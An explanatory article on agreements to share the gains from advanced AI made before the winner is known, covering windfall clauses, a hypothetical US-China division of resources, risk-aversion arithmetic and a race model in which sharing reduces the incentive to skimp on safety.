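# Agreements to share the gains from advanced AI, made before anyone knows who will control it

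## What it means to agree on sharing before the winner is known

In an ex ante sharing agreement, parties commit to sharing future gains before they know who will receive them. Several writers have proposed such agreements for artificial intelligence (AI). Companies and states are competing to build AI that could bring its owner extraordinary wealth or power, and no one can be sure which will succeed.

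Two companies that each have a real chance of building the dominant AI system could agree that whichever one does will give the other a fifth of its profits, though competition law restricts deals between rivals and might forbid this one. Either company could also promise, on its own, to give the public half of any profits above some very high level. The United States and China could agree today on a fixed division of whatever resources AI lets them reach, and keep to it whichever of them pulls ahead. A deal like this between states is the leading example in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay on bargains that people can strike only before, or early in, the transition to AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work).

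### Why the timing changes the bargain

These agreements are unusual mainly in their timing, since companies already give money away and states already tax profits. If a government waits until one company has won and then taxes it, the company has to pay, but the money goes mainly to that government's own citizens, as *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) points out. If everyone instead waits for a gift, the winner decides how much to give and can give nothing. When rivals agree before the result is known, each promises a share of its gains if it wins in return for a share of the other's if it loses. Once the result is known, the loser has nothing comparable to offer. Forethought compares this with insurance, where a homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy only if they agree to it before lightning hits the house.

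A tax enacted now on profits that no company yet earns is a borderline case. It comes before the winner is known, but the companies have not agreed to it, and a later legislature can repeal it.

O'Keefe and colleagues add a more practical reason to agree early. They expect talks to produce better decisions while economic circumstances are "calm" than "when some actors are much richer and others are resentful". This reason concerns the mood of the negotiations, so it could hold even if the parties had nothing to insure against.

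The pure case of agreeing in ignorance is John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn apply the phrase to the present, since nobody is sure when or where advanced AI will arrive, or who will build it. They concede that some places are less likely than others. In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020), O'Keefe applies the idea to the past, arguing that people who did not know whether they would live in an early or late industrial country would probably have wanted the gains divided more equally than they were.

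Real parties know more about their own positions than the parties behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. The American government, for example, knows which country it governs and roughly how good that country's AI companies are. An agreement still counts as ex ante as long as some real doubt about the outcome remains. How much doubt remains greatly affects the terms, because a party that puts its chances of winning at nine in ten will hold out for more than one that puts them at even.

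### What the parties stand to win, and what certainty is worth to them

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It need not produce a single winner, since electricity also transformed the economy and many firms in many countries sold it. Superintelligence is a higher bar than transformative AI, and means AI that greatly outstrips human cognitive abilities. Some writers think that whoever first has it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose their will on all rivals. An agreement to share profits could be worth having under any kind of transformative AI, but the deal between the United States and China is mostly about the harsher possibility, in which the loser keeps almost nothing.

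The case for sharing rests on risk aversion, which means preferring a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff because each extra unit is worth less than the last. Forethought gives an example with two unnamed agents and no AI. The agents could be farmers on opposite banks of a river. One bank will flood this year, and both are equally likely to flood. The farmer on the dry side will harvest 100 sacks of grain, and the other will harvest 25.

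Say that the benefit a farmer gets from a harvest is the square root of the number of sacks. Then 100 sacks give a benefit of 10 and 25 sacks give 5, so four times the grain does only twice the good. Before the flood, each farmer's expected benefit is

$$0.5 \times \sqrt{100} + 0.5 \times \sqrt{25} = 7.5.$$

Each farmer values the gamble exactly as much as a guaranteed harvest of $7.5^2 = 56.25$ sacks. This guaranteed amount is called the farmer's certainty equivalent. Because the gamble averages 62.5 sacks, each farmer would give up as much as 6.25 sacks on average to be rid of the risk.

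The farmers can remove this risk by agreeing beforehand to split the total harvest equally. The two harvests always add up to 125 sacks, so each farmer is certain to get 62.5, with a benefit of about 7.91. Both are better off, though neither has grown more grain. The surplus, meaning what is left of the total after each party has received its certainty equivalent, is $125 - 2 \times 56.25 = 12.5$ sacks. After the flood, the dry farmer would have no reason to make this agreement, since it would mean handing over 37.5 sacks and getting nothing in return.

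This result depends on two assumptions. If the farmers valued every sack equally, each would value the gamble at its average of 62.5 and the surplus would be zero. And if both banks always flooded together, neither farmer could cover the other's loss. Applying the example to AI therefore requires showing that companies or states are risk-averse about the prize, and that one's loss tends to come with another's gain. The second seems easy to grant for a race with one winner, but the first is less obvious, particularly for a company whose shareholders can invest in all the contestants.

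The farmers also know how large the total is, but nobody knows how large the gains from AI will be. Forethought treats this uncertainty about the total as a separate reason to trade. A wheat farmer who sells the crop in advance at a fixed price passes the risk to a speculator who minds it less, and both can be happy with the sale. A company's promise to the public involves both unknowns, since extreme profits may never exist and, if they do, another company may earn them.

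### Four forms, two kinds of recipient

The weakest form is a statement of principle, in which the signers say what they think is right. It normally specifies no sum or date, and nothing happens to a signer who ignores it. It is also quick to write and easy to join.

A contract sets out who owes what to whom and under which conditions, and a court can enforce it. It also needs a second party. O'Keefe and colleagues propose a "distributor" for this role, a body that receives the money and uses it for the public good. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute, O'Keefe says that part of the point is to distinguish organisations that have credibly committed themselves from those that merely say they want everyone to benefit.

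With an ownership structure, recipients get their share at the start. A company could issue stock now to a trust that holds it for the public, or two rivals could buy stakes in each other. The winner then does not have to decide to pay, because the recipient already owns part of the company. The risk is instead that later managers may dilute the stake or reorganise the company so that the gains bypass it.

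States would use a treaty, which can cover things no company can promise, such as territory or military restraint. But no stronger authority can hold two great powers to their word.

Whatever form the agreement takes, it matters who receives a share. Rivals who share with each other are doing what the farmers did. The public cannot join such a swap because it has no chance of winning, and so no possible winnings to offer in exchange. A company therefore needs another reason to promise the public money, and O'Keefe and colleagues suggest goodwill among customers, employees and governments. Bostrom and colleagues also make a moral argument, using the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If superintelligence carries a risk of catastrophe, she bears part of that risk without having been asked, so fairness requires that she also get part of the benefit. Either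 kind of sharing can happen without the other. Two companies could split everything evenly and leave the girl with nothing, or a company could give generously to the world while its defeated competitor goes bankrupt.

It also matters what they share. Money is the easiest thing to count and divide. Access, the right to use the AI systems themselves, is valuable only while the owner keeps them running and does not hold back the best ones. Control means a say in what the systems do, or in how people use the resources that AI opens up. Bostrom and colleagues argue that people are risk-averse about power much as they are about wealth, and that most would rather be certain of power over their own life than take a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of none. If that is right, an agreement that shares only money leaves out much of what people would want to insure, because one company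 could still end up in charge even if everyone is comfortable.

### Where the idea came from

The modern discussion goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In a passage on collaboration, he proposed a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and be guided by widely shared moral ideals. According to *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's guide to that passage, Bostrom thought starting early was good because nobody yet knows who will gain most from cooperating, but hard because few people yet regard the project as important. He thought a principle was feasible under those conditions because it would require little of people.

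Bostrom also suggested that a company could act on the principle by adopting a "windfall clause". Profits up to some very high ceiling, say a trillion dollars a year, would go to shareholders as usual, and everything above it would go to all of humanity. He thought that adopting the clause should cost a company practically nothing, since any given company was so unlikely to reach the ceiling. He offered a version for states too, in which a country whose output ever exceeded, say, 90% of the world's would distribute the excess evenly to all. The main doubt was whether parties would keep such commitments, and Bostrom acknowledged it when he described the guarantee as valuable "insofar as the commitments could be trusted". A participant in the *Superintelligence 28* discussion was blunter, saying that everyone would favour the principle before the technology existed, but that a party that gained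 an advantage would then be unlikely to share it.

In 2017 AI researchers and others drew up 23 principles in connection with a conference at Asilomar in California. The last of them, as the Future of Life Institute publishes it, stays close to Bostrom's wording but calls for benefit to all humanity "rather than one state or organization", which names the parties that would have to give something up. The institute's page lists 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 other people as signatories. California officially supported the principles in 2018, according to the Future of Life Institute (2018), and the California Legislature's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) reprints them and lists 1,797 researchers and 3,923 others. A text can gain wide support when it binds nobody to pay anything, but the principles are also vague. Principles 14 and 15 call for sharing the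 benefits and prosperity that AI creates. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency*, a critical response, objects that subsistence payments to people who lost their jobs might satisfy both, even while others became enormously wealthy.

OpenAI put a commitment to broadly shared benefits into its Charter in 2018. That summer O'Keefe, then an intern at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, began the legal research that became *The Windfall Clause*. He told the Future of Life Institute that people at the Oxford institute had liked Bostrom's suggestion for some time but had done little with it, because they were unsure whether company directors, who owe duties to shareholders, could lawfully give so much away. He concluded that American corporate law allowed it. The 2020 report turned Bostrom's few sentences into a draft contract between companies and the public. Forethought's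 2026 essay returns to the other half of his idea, sharing between rivals, especially states.

People hold five main views of these agreements. The most favourable is that every party does better with a sure share than with a gamble for everything, so each has a selfish reason to sign. A related view is that sharing makes winning matter less, which weakens the temptation to neglect safety to finish first. Critics of both views argue that the winner will have no reason to share the gains once it has won, and that nobody may be able to force it to. Other critics argue that the companies or governments that sign early may not be the ones that end up in control. The fifth view is that people should settle the matter later, when they understand it better, or leave it to governments.

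## The case that a sure share is better than a gamble for everything

The selfish case for sharing between rivals is that a sure share can be worth more than a gamble with the same average payoff. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the United States and China would both prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's future power and resources to a 20% chance of all of them and an 80% chance of none. Both countries could therefore bind themselves now to a deal under which whichever first builds superintelligence respects the other's sovereignty and shares the benefits.

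Anyone who is risk-averse will prefer the sure share, almost by definition. The comparison cannot show whether governments are risk-averse about a prize of this kind, or how much they would gain from the guarantee. The size of the gain matters because negotiating and policing such a deal would be expensive. Forethought's 2026 essay estimates that gain.

### Two great powers at even odds

In Forethought's example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage and end up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. Both governments understand this and think each side has an even chance of winning. They also value every tenfold increase in resources equally, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

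A base-10 logarithm captures this attitude. It gives 1 unit a benefit of 0, 100 units a benefit of 2 and 10,000 units a benefit of 4. Without a deal, each government's expected benefit is

$$0.5 \times \log_{10}(10{,}000) + 0.5 \times \log_{10}(1) = 0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 0 = 2.$$

A guaranteed 100 units also gives a benefit of 2, so 100 units is each side's certainty equivalent. An even split would give each of them 5,000 units, fifty times as much. The surplus is

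$$10{,}000 - 100 - 100 = 9{,}800,$$

or 98% of everything there is to divide.

This works even though both governments would rather race than leave things as they are. To each, the gamble is as good as a guaranteed 100 units, ten times what it has now, but a deal would be far better.

The two powers also have a lot of room to bargain. Each side gains from any deal that leaves it more than 100 units, so every division between 1% and 99% is better for both than no deal. Forethought adds that they could spend part of the surplus on moral public goods, which are things that many people value on moral grounds whoever pays for them. A bargain between rivals would then benefit the public too, but only if the rivals chose to spend the surplus this way.

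Under these assumptions, even a very uneven deal would help a lot. If the winner promised to leave the loser 100 units and kept the other 9,900, each government's expected benefit would rise from 2 to about 3.0, which is as good as a guaranteed 995 units. An even split would raise it to about 3.7, so promising the loser 1% of the prize achieves more than half the improvement of an even split. A bare guarantee of national survival, which is roughly the sovereignty half of the deal MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, could therefore be worth signing even if the parties never agreed on how to divide the rest.

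### How much depends on the value of an extra unit

These figures all depend on the logarithm, and they change a lot under a different assumption. With the square root used for the two farmers, a government gets a benefit of 100 from 10,000 units and a benefit of 1 from 1 unit. The gamble's expected benefit is 50.5, so its certainty equivalent is $50.5^2$, or about 2,550 units. The surplus falls by half, to about 4,900. If both governments value every unit equally, the gamble is worth its average of about 5,000 units to each, and the surplus is zero, as it would be for the farmers if they did the same.

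Economists describe these attitudes with an index of relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly an extra unit loses value as a party grows richer. The index is 0 for a party that values every unit equally, 0.5 for one whose utility is the square root of its wealth, and 1 for one whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people usually have an index above 1, and that US federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis assume 1.4. An index of 1.4 makes the case for a deal even stronger than in Forethought's example.

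| How both parties value resources | Index of relative risk aversion | Value of an extra unit after holdings double | Certainty equivalent of the gamble | Surplus from a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every unit equally | 0 | unchanged | about 5,000 | none |
| Square root | 0.5 | 71% of what it was | about 2,550 | about 4,900 |
| Logarithm | 1 | 50% of what it was | 100 | 9,800 |
| Figure in the American guidelines | 1.4 | 38% of what it was | about 5 | about 9,990 |

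The last row doesn't settle the question, because the guidelines concern citizens' ordinary incomes, and a government deciding about a thousandfold increase in its country's resources might think quite differently. The reading guide *Superintelligence 28* gives one reason. A rich person today soon runs out of time to enjoy more entertainment, so extra money is worth little. If future resources can buy more time, the value of having more of them may fall much more slowly.

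The surplus also depends on how badly the loser does, even if both sides stay equally risk-averse. Suppose utility is still logarithmic and the odds are still even, but the winner takes 9,000 units and the loser keeps 1,000. Each side's certainty equivalent rises from 100 units to 3,000, and the surplus falls from 9,800 to 4,000.

People who study the race disagree about which of these situations is closer to the truth. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writes that the United States or China may fear economic, technological and military subjugation if it believes the other is on the verge of superintelligence. He adds that great powers facing such threats have sometimes started preventive wars. A government with that fear will estimate the loser's share at close to zero. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a decisive strategic advantage may be less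 likely than it seems, even for whoever develops AGI first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic paper on whether two states would race or pause, treats the size of the winner's advantage as a variable, which seems right because nobody knows how large it would be.

Doubts about whether either country could gain a decisive strategic advantage weaken the insurance argument, but probably not enough to defeat it. Suppose the race produces a dominant winner only half the time, and otherwise leaves each country with 5,000 units. Under logarithmic utility, each country would value the race the same as a guaranteed 707 units or so, and the surplus from sharing would still be about 8,590. For a country this risk-averse, a moderate chance of losing nearly everything is enough to make the deal attractive. If neither country could ever dominate the other, they might still want to share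 for other reasons, but they would have little to insure against.

### What the veil of ignorance adds

So far the argument has relied only on self-interest, but Forethought also connects it to an argument about fairness that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi and to Rawls. Harsanyi showed in 1955 that if people behind the veil try to maximise their expected benefit, they will all prefer the arrangement with the highest weighted sum of everyone's benefits. Rawls thought people in this position would be more cautious and choose the arrangement whose worst-off member does best.

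Harsanyi's and Rawls's approaches both recommend an even split in the example with the logarithm, because it maximises the sum of the two countries' benefits and also gives the worse-off country as much as possible. Their recommendations differ when every unit is equally valuable. A person following Harsanyi would then be indifferent between an even split and one country taking everything, because the total benefit is the same. A person following Rawls would still insist on the even split. Rawls's approach therefore supports sharing even where the surplus is zero, but it assumes a caution that real governments may not have.

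Real parties have some idea of their odds, so they are behind only a partial veil of ignorance, which can greatly change the terms they accept. In the example, a government that believes it has a probability $p$ of winning has a certainty equivalent of $10^{4p}$ units. At even odds, this is 100 for both sides. A government with an 80% chance would refuse anything below about 1,585 units, while its rival would settle for 7. The surplus also shrinks as the odds become more uneven. Forethought expects agreements to come closer to maximising everyone's welfare when ignorance is spread more evenly. After the outcome is known, agreements depend mostly on who can threaten whom.

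The parties also know what they value. Rawls kept even this from the people in his thought experiment, because someone who knows their own religion or ideology will favour rules that suit it. American and Chinese leaders know which political system they would hate to live under, however unsure they are about who will win the race.

Another gap is that Harsanyi and Rawls put everyone behind the veil, while a deal between the United States and China has only two parties. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a short summary of the essay, presents the basic case for such agreements as one where the parties gain and "nobody else is hurt". That is easier to believe of two people insuring each other's wealth than of two governments dividing most of the world's future resources. Brazil or Nigeria would have done no better if one superpower had taken everything, but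 they might have done better if no one had dominated and the two superpowers had not already promised the resources to each other.

Forethought replies to outsiders that two centres of power are better than one. A lone autocrat could impose one set of values on everyone, and nobody could leave. With two systems, people could compare them, and groups with different moral aims could trade, each giving way on what matters less to it. Someone who is unsure which values are right has reason to want this, even with no stake in either country. The argument also supports spreading power beyond two countries, so it gives only qualified support to a deal that shares power between two.

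### Parties that want all of it

Some people value resources linearly, or nearly so. Someone who wants as many good lives as possible to exist can use the ten-thousandth star as well as the first. Forethought accepts that a person's impartial values may scale this way. If both sides in the example had such values, insurance would give them no reason to sign.

A deal is still possible if only one party is like this. Suppose the American government values every unit equally, the Chinese government still values each tenfold increase equally, and each is equally likely to win control. The Americans will turn down anything below about 5,000 units, and the Chinese will accept anything above 100. Every deal that gives the Americans between 5,000 and 9,900 units leaves both better off, and the surplus is still about 4,900. The party that cares less about risk gets the larger share, much as an insurer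 expects to profit from its customers.

The same difference lets people trade over an unknown total, as the wheat farmer did with the speculator. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob will each own either 100 units or 10, with equal probability, depending on the size of the total. Annie values every unit equally, while Bob's benefit grows with the logarithm of what he owns. Bob agrees to give Annie 30 units if the total is large, and Annie agrees to give Bob 8 if it is small. Annie's average rises from 55 units to 66. Bob ends up with 70 or 18 units instead of 100 or 10, and his certainty equivalent rises from 31.6 units to 35.5. A fund devoted to maximising the good it does could take Annie's side of such a trade with a risk-averse company or government.

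Two parties that both value resources linearly need another reason to agree, and avoiding the damage a race could do may be one. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if cooperation helps the world reach great abundance safely, a smaller share of the larger total could exceed what a country should expect from trying to win. Suppose that racing carries a 20% chance of a disaster that leaves both countries with nothing, and that each otherwise has an even chance of taking all 10,000 units. Each country's average falls to 4,000 units, so a deal that avoids the disaster creates a surplus of 2,000 even without risk aversion. That surplus comes entirely from preventing the disaster, so a treaty that divided the winnings but left both countries racing just as recklessly would gain them nothing.

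A government set on total victory is harder to satisfy. If it values only control of the whole world, a guaranteed half is no better than nothing, while the gamble offers some chance of getting what it wants. *The puzzle of war*, a post for non-specialists on why states fight when a bargain would leave both better off, lists hatred, honour, sacred values and a taste for risk among the motives that can make fighting a sensible means to an end. Larger side payments are unlikely to win over a government with these motives. Forethought's point about moral uncertainty might persuade a leader who is unsure whether his country's values should govern everyone, but leaders bent on total victory presumably don't have such doubts.

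It is difficult to judge from what governments say how common these aims are. According to *Against racing to AGI*, influential political actors increasingly believe that a race is very likely and that their own country should try to win it. This is weaker evidence of a desire for total victory than it may seem, because a very risk-averse government would also try to win if no one had offered it a deal. In the example, anything that raises its chance of winning also raises its chance of escaping ruin. Telling the two kinds of government apart would take an actual offer, or at least serious talks.

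### When both sides expect to win

Even two risk-averse governments can fail to agree if they are too optimistic. Suppose each believes that it has a 95% chance of gaining the decisive strategic advantage. They cannot both be right, since the two chances should add up to 100%. But each government acts on its own estimate, and each has a certainty equivalent of

$$10^{4 \times 0.95} = 10^{3.8} \approx 6{,}310 \text{ units}.$$

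An even split offers each side 5,000 units, so both will refuse it. No other split can work either, because together they demand about 12,620 units and there are only 10,000.

In this version of the example, only extreme overconfidence prevents a deal. If both sides put their chances at 90%, each demands about 3,980 units, so both would still accept an even split. The deal fails only when both put their chances above about 92%. With the square root, it fails once both put them above 70%, which seems plausible for two proud governments with secret research programmes. If both value every unit equally, any optimism prevents a deal. Less risk-averse parties therefore need more accurate estimates to reach an agreement.

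Some evidence suggests that such estimates are likely to be overconfident. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, and collected over 60,000 judgements of how likely statements were to be true. Most of the statements concerned present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When officials gave a statement a 90% chance, it was true only 57% of the time. When they claimed to be completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They were even more overconfident on questions about the future, although those questions may have been harder.

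One of Friedman's experiments is closer to the case of two rivals. He asked some officials how likely it was that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and asked others how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more. The average answers to such a pair should add up to 100%. Across 280 questions of this kind, they added up to 110%. Friedman suggests that this tendency to believe statements too readily may contribute to mutual optimism in war, in which both sides overestimate their chances.

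If Washington and Beijing erred by the same amount, each would put its own chances at 55%. With the logarithm, each would demand about 158 units instead of 100, which hardly matters. Even with the square root, a surplus of about 3,850 units would remain. So the 110% figure is little reason to expect overconfidence to prevent a deal between strongly risk-averse powers.

Governments could do worse than that, however, because the officials were leaning towards whichever statement they read, and nothing in the experiment appealed to their national loyalty. But they were also answering a survey quickly, whereas a government would have many people study the question. Friedman thinks it unclear whether official procedures reduce such biases or make them worse. His sample also includes no Chinese officials, although China is one of the two countries in the leading example.

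Training helps a little. Friedman had some officials spend about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier groups had been, and their average error score fell from 0.291 to 0.274. But even the trained officials did worse on average than someone who answered 50% to every question, which would have scored 0.250.

Parties can make honest mistakes, but they can also gain by exaggerating. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), Fearon says the central puzzle about war is that wars are costly but keep happening. One of his explanations, as *The puzzle of war* summarises it, is that states have private information and a reason to misrepresent it. The same applies to AI. A government with a strong secret programme and one with a weak programme would both like to demand more than half, but the strong one may not want to prove its strength by revealing its programme. Neither can easily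 tell whether the other is bluffing, so both may hold out for shares that add up to more than the whole.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that each side could give its secrets to an AI delegate. The delegates would negotiate, report the deal and forget everything else. A strong party could then show that it was strong without giving its rival the details. But both governments would have to trust such systems while the race was still undecided, and each would have to be sure that the other had told its delegate the truth.

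### When the people who decide are not the people who lose

A president and a few advisers choose between a gamble and a guarantee on behalf of the United States, and their own prospects can differ from the country's. *The puzzle of war* notes that bargains can fail when elites each respond rationally to domestic political pressures but together produce a result that is irrational for the country.

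Some leaders might keep their money and comfort after a national defeat. Suppose each leader would feel the defeat as if the country had kept 1,000 units instead of 1. With logarithmic utility and even odds, the smallest sure share each leader would accept rises from 100 units to about 3,160. An even split is still larger than that. It becomes unacceptable only if both leaders would feel defeat as if the country had kept more than 2,500 units, a quarter of what the winner has. A leader would have to be very well protected to feel that way, and a rival with a decisive strategic advantage could choose to remove the protection. Rulers may even have more to fear than ordinary citizens, because a victorious rival would want to replace them first.

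Timing is probably the more serious problem. A president who signs a sharing agreement can expect opponents to call it a surrender immediately, while the benefit may arrive years later under somebody else. A leader with two years left in office could reasonably decide that racing is safer for their career, even if a deal would be safer for the country. The problem is smaller because the agreement costs nothing until someone wins, but opponents can still attack it before any payment is due.

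Executives face a version of the same problem. Shareholders can protect themselves by investing in all the competing companies. A chief executive has much more to insure, because their fortune and reputation depend on one company. But the chief executive may also be the person least willing to admit that the company could lose.

Guaranteeing a country a share does not guarantee that its citizens will get any of it. The United States could receive its full 5,000 units under a treaty and leave nearly all of them to a small group. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore also apply the argument within countries. They suggest that virtually everyone in the United States might now agree that no person or tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government, because hardly anyone can expect to be in that group. As it becomes clearer who could gain such power from AI, those people will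 have more reason and more ability to resist the restriction. Some politicians and executives can already see that they are much better placed than an ordinary voter to gain such power, and their support is the hardest to win by appealing to self-interest.

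## The case that sharing the prize makes developers less willing to neglect safety

Sharing the gains from advanced AI might help prevent a disaster, which would benefit even parties with no use for insurance. A developer with less to gain from finishing first has less reason to skip precautions that slow it down, and every developer may be better off if none of them skips any. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013; journal version 2016) modeled a race to build AI mathematically. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added a promise to give away part of the prize and calculated how much safer the race would become.

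### How the race model works

Several teams compete to build a very powerful AI. Each team's capability $c$ represents its talent, money and other resources, and is equally likely to be any value between 0 and a maximum $\mu$. Each team chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins.

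Only the winner's precautions matter. A winner with safety level $s$ builds a working, profitable AI with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, $1-e$ if a rival wins safely, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Here $e$ is enmity, or how bad a team considers a rival's safe victory, from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

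Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities. The most capable team would like to be completely safe, but if it takes too many precautions, the second team can overtake it by taking fewer. Call the gap between their capabilities $\Delta$. If the leader's safety level is $s$, the second team must cut its own to just under $s-\Delta$ to win, which would give it a payoff of about $s-\Delta$. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is $(1-e)s$. The second team is indifferent between the two when

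$$s - \Delta = (1-e)s, \quad \text{or} \quad s = \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

The leader's best safety level is therefore its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4 and accepts a 60% chance of disaster. If it chose 0.6 instead, the second team could win with a safety level of almost 0.4. That would be worth more to the second team than the 0.3 it could expect if the leader won.

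To find the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues average over all the leads that could occur. With $n$ teams, and a maximum capability at least as large as enmity, the probability of disaster is

$$1 - \frac{\mu}{(n+1)e}\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{e}{\mu}\right)^{n+1}\right].$$

For two teams, a maximum capability of 2 and enmity of 0.5, the risk of disaster is 22.9%. The leader is far enough ahead to be completely safe in 56% of races, and all the danger comes from closer races. Each team has an even chance of winning, so its expected payoff is $0.771 \times (0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5)$, or about 0.578.

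The risk is lower when the teams know less. In the same example, it falls to 19% if each team knows only its own capability, and to zero if no team knows even its own. When a team cannot tell how close its rival is, each precaution it drops adds only a small chance of overtaking.

### Adding a promise to give money away

Bova and colleagues suppose that every firm signs a windfall clause before anyone's capability is known. The winner must give a share $t$ of the prize, called the pledged windfall, to good causes. Firms may care less about these causes than about their own profits. Donation enmity, $w$, measures this on the same scale as enmity. At 0, a firm values the donation as highly as its own profits, and at 1, it finds the donation as bad as a disaster.

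A safe win is now worth $(1-t) + t(1-w)$ to the winner, which simplifies to $1-tw$. A firm that loses to a safe winner gets $(1-t)(1-e) + t(1-w)$. Compared with the original race, all payoffs shrink by the factor $1-tw$, and enmity falls to

$$e' = e \times \frac{1-t}{1-tw}.$$

Sharing the prize lowers the enmity between firms, so losing is less bad compared with winning. The second firm then has less reason to cut corners to overtake the leader, and the leader can take more precautions. Sharing also makes the payoffs smaller, but this does not change anyone's behaviour because it affects winning and losing in the same proportion.

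If the firms pledge half the prize and have a donation enmity of 0.2, payoffs shrink by a tenth and enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.28. A leader 0.2 ahead then chooses a safety level of 0.72 instead of 0.4. On average, the risk of disaster falls from 22.9% to 13.2%, and each firm's expected payoff rises from 0.578 to 0.672.

Both firms do better even though the winner gives half its prize away. About a fifth of the improvement comes from a losing firm preferring to see the money spent on good causes rather than kept by its rival. The rest comes from having fewer disasters. Neither gain requires the firms to be risk-averse.

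A bigger pledge works even better in this example. If the winner must give everything away, no firm minds which one wins, the leader takes full precautions, and each firm gets $1-w$, where $w$ is donation enmity. This beats having no clause as long as $w$ is below $1 - 0.578$, or about 0.42. But firms in the model already have their capabilities and do not need to raise money. A real company that had pledged its whole prize would find it hard to attract investors, so the results for partial pledges are probably more useful.

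The choice of causes therefore affects safety as well as fairness. If the firms pledge half the prize but have a donation enmity of 0.6, the risk still falls, to 16.8%, but each firm's expected payoff drops to 0.478, so the firms would refuse to sign. They could lower their donation enmity by choosing causes close to their own interests, but the public might then benefit less from the money.

The same reasoning applies to sharing between rivals, though Bova and colleagues do not work through this case. Suppose the winner gives a fifth of the prize to the other firm, and each firm values money in its rival's hands at $1-e$. In the example, the risk falls to about 16%, compared with 19% if the same fifth goes to causes with a donation enmity of 0.2. Sharing with the rival lowers the risk more because the money goes directly to the firm that might otherwise cut corners to overtake. An even split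 removes the risk, because the two firms end up equally well off whoever wins.

### When firms would be keenest to join

Firms have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous. The table starts from the example and changes one feature at a time, using Bova and colleagues' formulas. The last column gives the highest donation enmity at which firms would still prefer pledging the whole prize to having no clause.

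| Race | Risk of disaster without a clause | Each firm's expected payoff without a clause | Highest acceptable donation enmity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms, maximum capability 2, enmity 0.5 | 23% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Three firms | 32% | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Five firms | 45% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Enmity of 1 | 42% | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Maximum capability of 1 | 42% | 0.44 | 0.56 |

More rivals make a close race more likely, and higher enmity makes losing worse. A lower maximum capability means the AI is easier to build relative to making it safe, so firms are closer together and dropping a precaution is more likely to change who wins. In each case firms expect less from the race as it stands, so they will accept a less attractive clause. With three or more firms, they would sign even if they disliked the donation somewhat more than a rival's victory. Bova and colleagues warn policymakers not to make the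 race more dangerous in order to get signatures, because the attempt to agree might fail and leave firms in a more dangerous race.

These results apply to companies that correctly understand how risky the race is. A company that thinks its own methods are safe will see no disaster to avoid and will judge the clause only by what it costs. So the most dangerous race could be one in which no company wants to sign because they are all overconfident about safety.

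Bova and colleagues also find that firms often have a stronger reason to join once they know each other's capabilities, although a leader far enough ahead to be completely safe would then only lose money by signing. Their reasons for starting early are practical. Persuading every competitor takes time, and safety research may need to begin soon.

### What the result assumes

In the model, a disaster leaves every firm with nothing, which gives firms a common loss to avoid. Bova and colleagues note that the disaster need not be an extinction, since a serious accident that led governments to ban the technology would also hurt all the firms equally. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) instead describes a race game in which a setback wipes out only the earnings of the company that took the risk. A windfall clause could still encourage caution there, because it would shrink the prize for winning but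 not the ordinary earnings that a setback would destroy. But companies need less outside encouragement to be careful when they bear the losses from their own recklessness.

Enmity also depends on how bad the disaster would be for the company itself. A company that would go bankrupt after either a disaster or a rival's victory has enmity of 1, even if the disaster would also kill millions of people. A company whose leaders expect a disaster to kill them and their families has enmity close to 0, because they see losing to a rival as minor by comparison. This second company would be careful even without a clause. The clause matters most for companies that fear losing about as much as a disaster, and these may be the least interested in discussing safety.

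The model also assumes that precautions only slow a team down. A participant in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the model, objected that developers need some safety for their systems to work in practice. For example, a company can't sell an assistant that ignores its instructions. Commercial pressure might therefore produce some precautions without any sharing, although it would do less to prevent dangers that appear only once a system is very capable. Bova and colleagues make the related assumption that no firm can earn windfall profits without risking disaster. If a company could become extremely rich from safe products, the clause would take its money without making anyone safer.

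Every firm must also take part. In the version that Bova and colleagues study, the clause takes effect only if all competitors have signed, so no firm has to give money away while its rivals keep theirs.

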